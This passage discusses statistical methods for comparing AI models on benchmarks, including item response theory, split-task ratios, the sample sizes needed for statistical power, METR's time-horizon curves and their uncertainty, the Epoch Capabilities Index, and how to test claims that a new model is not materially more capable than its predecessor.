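At any level of difficulty, the chance that only A solves a task, divided by the chance that only B does, is e raised to the power of the ability gap. If 10 tasks are solved only by A and 5 only by B, the estimated gap is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, however many tasks both models solved. Davidson's model of chess draws has the same property. The 475 tasks that both models solved don't affect the estimated gap between them, but they can show how both compare with other models. If most models fail a task that A and B solve, A and B are probably both strong.

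The method doesn't work on a benchmark that is too easy. Without a prior, it gives any model that solves every task an infinite ability estimate, so it can't distinguish between two such models.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) applied item response theory to METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. METR had measured or estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, so Nguyen and Fithian could compare this time with the task's difficulty for AI.

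Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans took, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The statistical models predicted success on results not used to fit them better than a straight line did.

They also allowed for the fact that repeated runs of the same AI model on the same task tend to agree. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, for example, six runs would contain only as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

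### Harder tasks and their cost

The next table shows why harder tasks separate models better. It assumes that all tasks in a benchmark are equally hard and that A's ability is 0.69 higher than B's, which means A wins two split tasks for every one it loses.

| Average pass rate | Gap between scores | Share of tasks that are split | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7 points | 2% | 3,400 |
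| 97% | 2 points | 6% | 1,150 |
| 90% | 6 points | 19% | 370 |
| 50% | 17 points | 51% | 140 |
| 12% | 7 points | 22% | 320 |

As with unbalanced chess openings, the best tasks are those a model is about as likely to solve as to fail. Tasks that are too hard also produce ties, because both models fail.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The best model scores 12%, which leaves plenty of room for future models to improve, but weaker models may all score close to zero. A benchmark for comparing models of very different strength needs tasks that range from easy to hard.

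Hard tasks take a lot of work to prepare. METR typically has about four people attempt each task to measure how long it takes. If each attempt took 27 hours, four attempts at each of 50 tasks would take 5,400 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Someone also has to write the tasks and check the scoring.

When computers can't check the answers, people have to judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, METR's researchers scored new evaluations designed by AI models and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Broad grades like these show progress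 over a year, but two models released a month apart could easily get the same grade.

Reducing the noise in a benchmark's scores can improve it without making its tasks harder. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured the signal of 30 benchmarks (how well they separate better models from worse ones) and their noise (how much their scores fluctuate between steps of a model's training). Using results from 375 models, it found that benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were more reliable for making decisions based on small experiments. Leaving out the noisiest parts of a benchmark also made the results more reliable.

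### METR's time horizons

METR reports a model's ability as a length of time. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and p is the model's chance of success. The curve crosses 50% at t = 2^(α/β), which METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

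The tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores the results. METR usually sets the human time for a task to the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts, but it relies on expert estimates for some tasks. These people are professionals new to the task, so someone who already knew the project might finish sooner.

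In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon had been about an hour. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR's estimates became less precise as models approached the top of its previous set of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the others.

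The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its estimated time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least sometimes, including four reliably. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval came from extending the curve beyond the data. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

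A model's measured time horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, because it failed every task between two and four hours and this pulled the curve down. The article objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

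METR (March 2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often makes horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

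The trend is more stable than the horizons because many errors affect all models alike. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would double too, but the ratio between any two models would stay the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks wouldn't cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which could change the doubling time.

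Comparing two models' separate intervals also wastes information if both models attempted the same tasks. A tester can instead draw repeated random samples of the tasks, calculate both horizons from each sample, and find an interval for their ratio. If a sample includes many easy tasks, both horizons rise together, so the ratio changes less than either horizon does.

Cotra raises a more basic problem with very long tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people can usually split a months-long software project into smaller pieces. An AI model that can reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to complete much larger projects one piece at a time. The time a project takes people would then no longer indicate how hard it is for AI.

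### Joining benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can distinguish the weakest models from one another and also the strongest. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item response theory. This kind of index can give each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other results connect those tests. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index is harder to interpret than METR's horizons because it has no outside unit such as human time.

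The gap between two models depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Suppose A and B score 97% and 96% on a mathematics benchmark, and 60% and 40% on a legal one. A's lead in log-odds is 0.30 in mathematics and 0.81 in law, and the simple average is 0.55. Adding another mathematics benchmark with the same scores lowers the average to 0.47, while adding another legal one raises it to 0.64.

Wrong answer keys can have a large effect near the top of the scale. If both models answered 2% of the mathematics tasks correctly but wrong keys marked those answers as failures, correcting the keys would raise A's lead in mathematics from 0.30 to 0.70. The estimates can also change when a new model is added. If it does unexpectedly well on one benchmark and badly on another, the estimated difficulty of both may change, and with it the scores of older models.

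Epoch AI used the index and three other measures to test whether AI progress had sped up. It found a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but few benchmarks covered a wide enough range of models. Epoch also warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR used the index in a study of AI research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That ratio assumes that one point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level. If a point near the top represents less progress than one lower down, part of the measured acceleration comes from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch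 between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal steps on a scale can differ greatly in difficulty.

Converting one scale into another adds uncertainty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from the index with figures from work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. They certainly can't be used to predict a horizon for that work. But the inferred and internal horizons could each be right for their own tasks, because METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

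### Is a new model no more capable than the last?

A developer might argue that a new model needs no extra safeguards because it is not materially more capable than the previous one. This is a claim of equivalence, so the developer has to show that any gain is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Only the upper limit on the gain matters, because the argument still holds if the new model is worse than the old one.

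Suppose A is the new model in the 500-task example and B is the old one. With 95% confidence, A's true lead is less than 2.3 percentage points, so the claim that A is "not materially more capable" passes with a margin of three points. But that margin means little on such an easy benchmark. If the old model had scored 98%, no successor could have gained more than two points, and even a perfect model would have passed.

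The ratio of split tasks leads to a different conclusion, because the same results can't rule out that A alone solves six tasks for every one that B alone solves. The developer would need about 150 split tasks to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio above 1.5, even if the two models were equally good. If 3% of tasks are split, that requires a benchmark of about 5,000 tasks.

Time horizons have a similar problem. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a developer who wants to rule out a doubling must show that the new model is less than 3.6 months of progress ahead. Suppose both models have the same estimated horizon, and each estimate has an independent 95% margin of a factor of two. The upper limit for the ratio of their true horizons is then 2.3, so even identical estimates can't rule out a doubling.

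METR (2026) addressed a different kind of claim in its work on Claude Opus 5.5. Before the model's release, METR tested it using five tasks over ten business days. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Anthropic published a summary in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. Both questions are about whether AI has crossed a threshold, and Opus 5.5 could be much more capable than its predecessor and still fall below it. A "no" to either question therefore wouldn't show that the two models are equivalent.

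A short or poorly designed evaluation may miss what a new model can do, which makes it easier to claim that the model is equivalent to its predecessor. One safeguard is to include comparisons where the tester already knows there is a difference, as in the earlier method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts. A developer evaluating a new model could also test an older model that is clearly weaker. If the benchmark can't separate those two, a tie between the new model and its predecessor is no evidence that they are equally capable.
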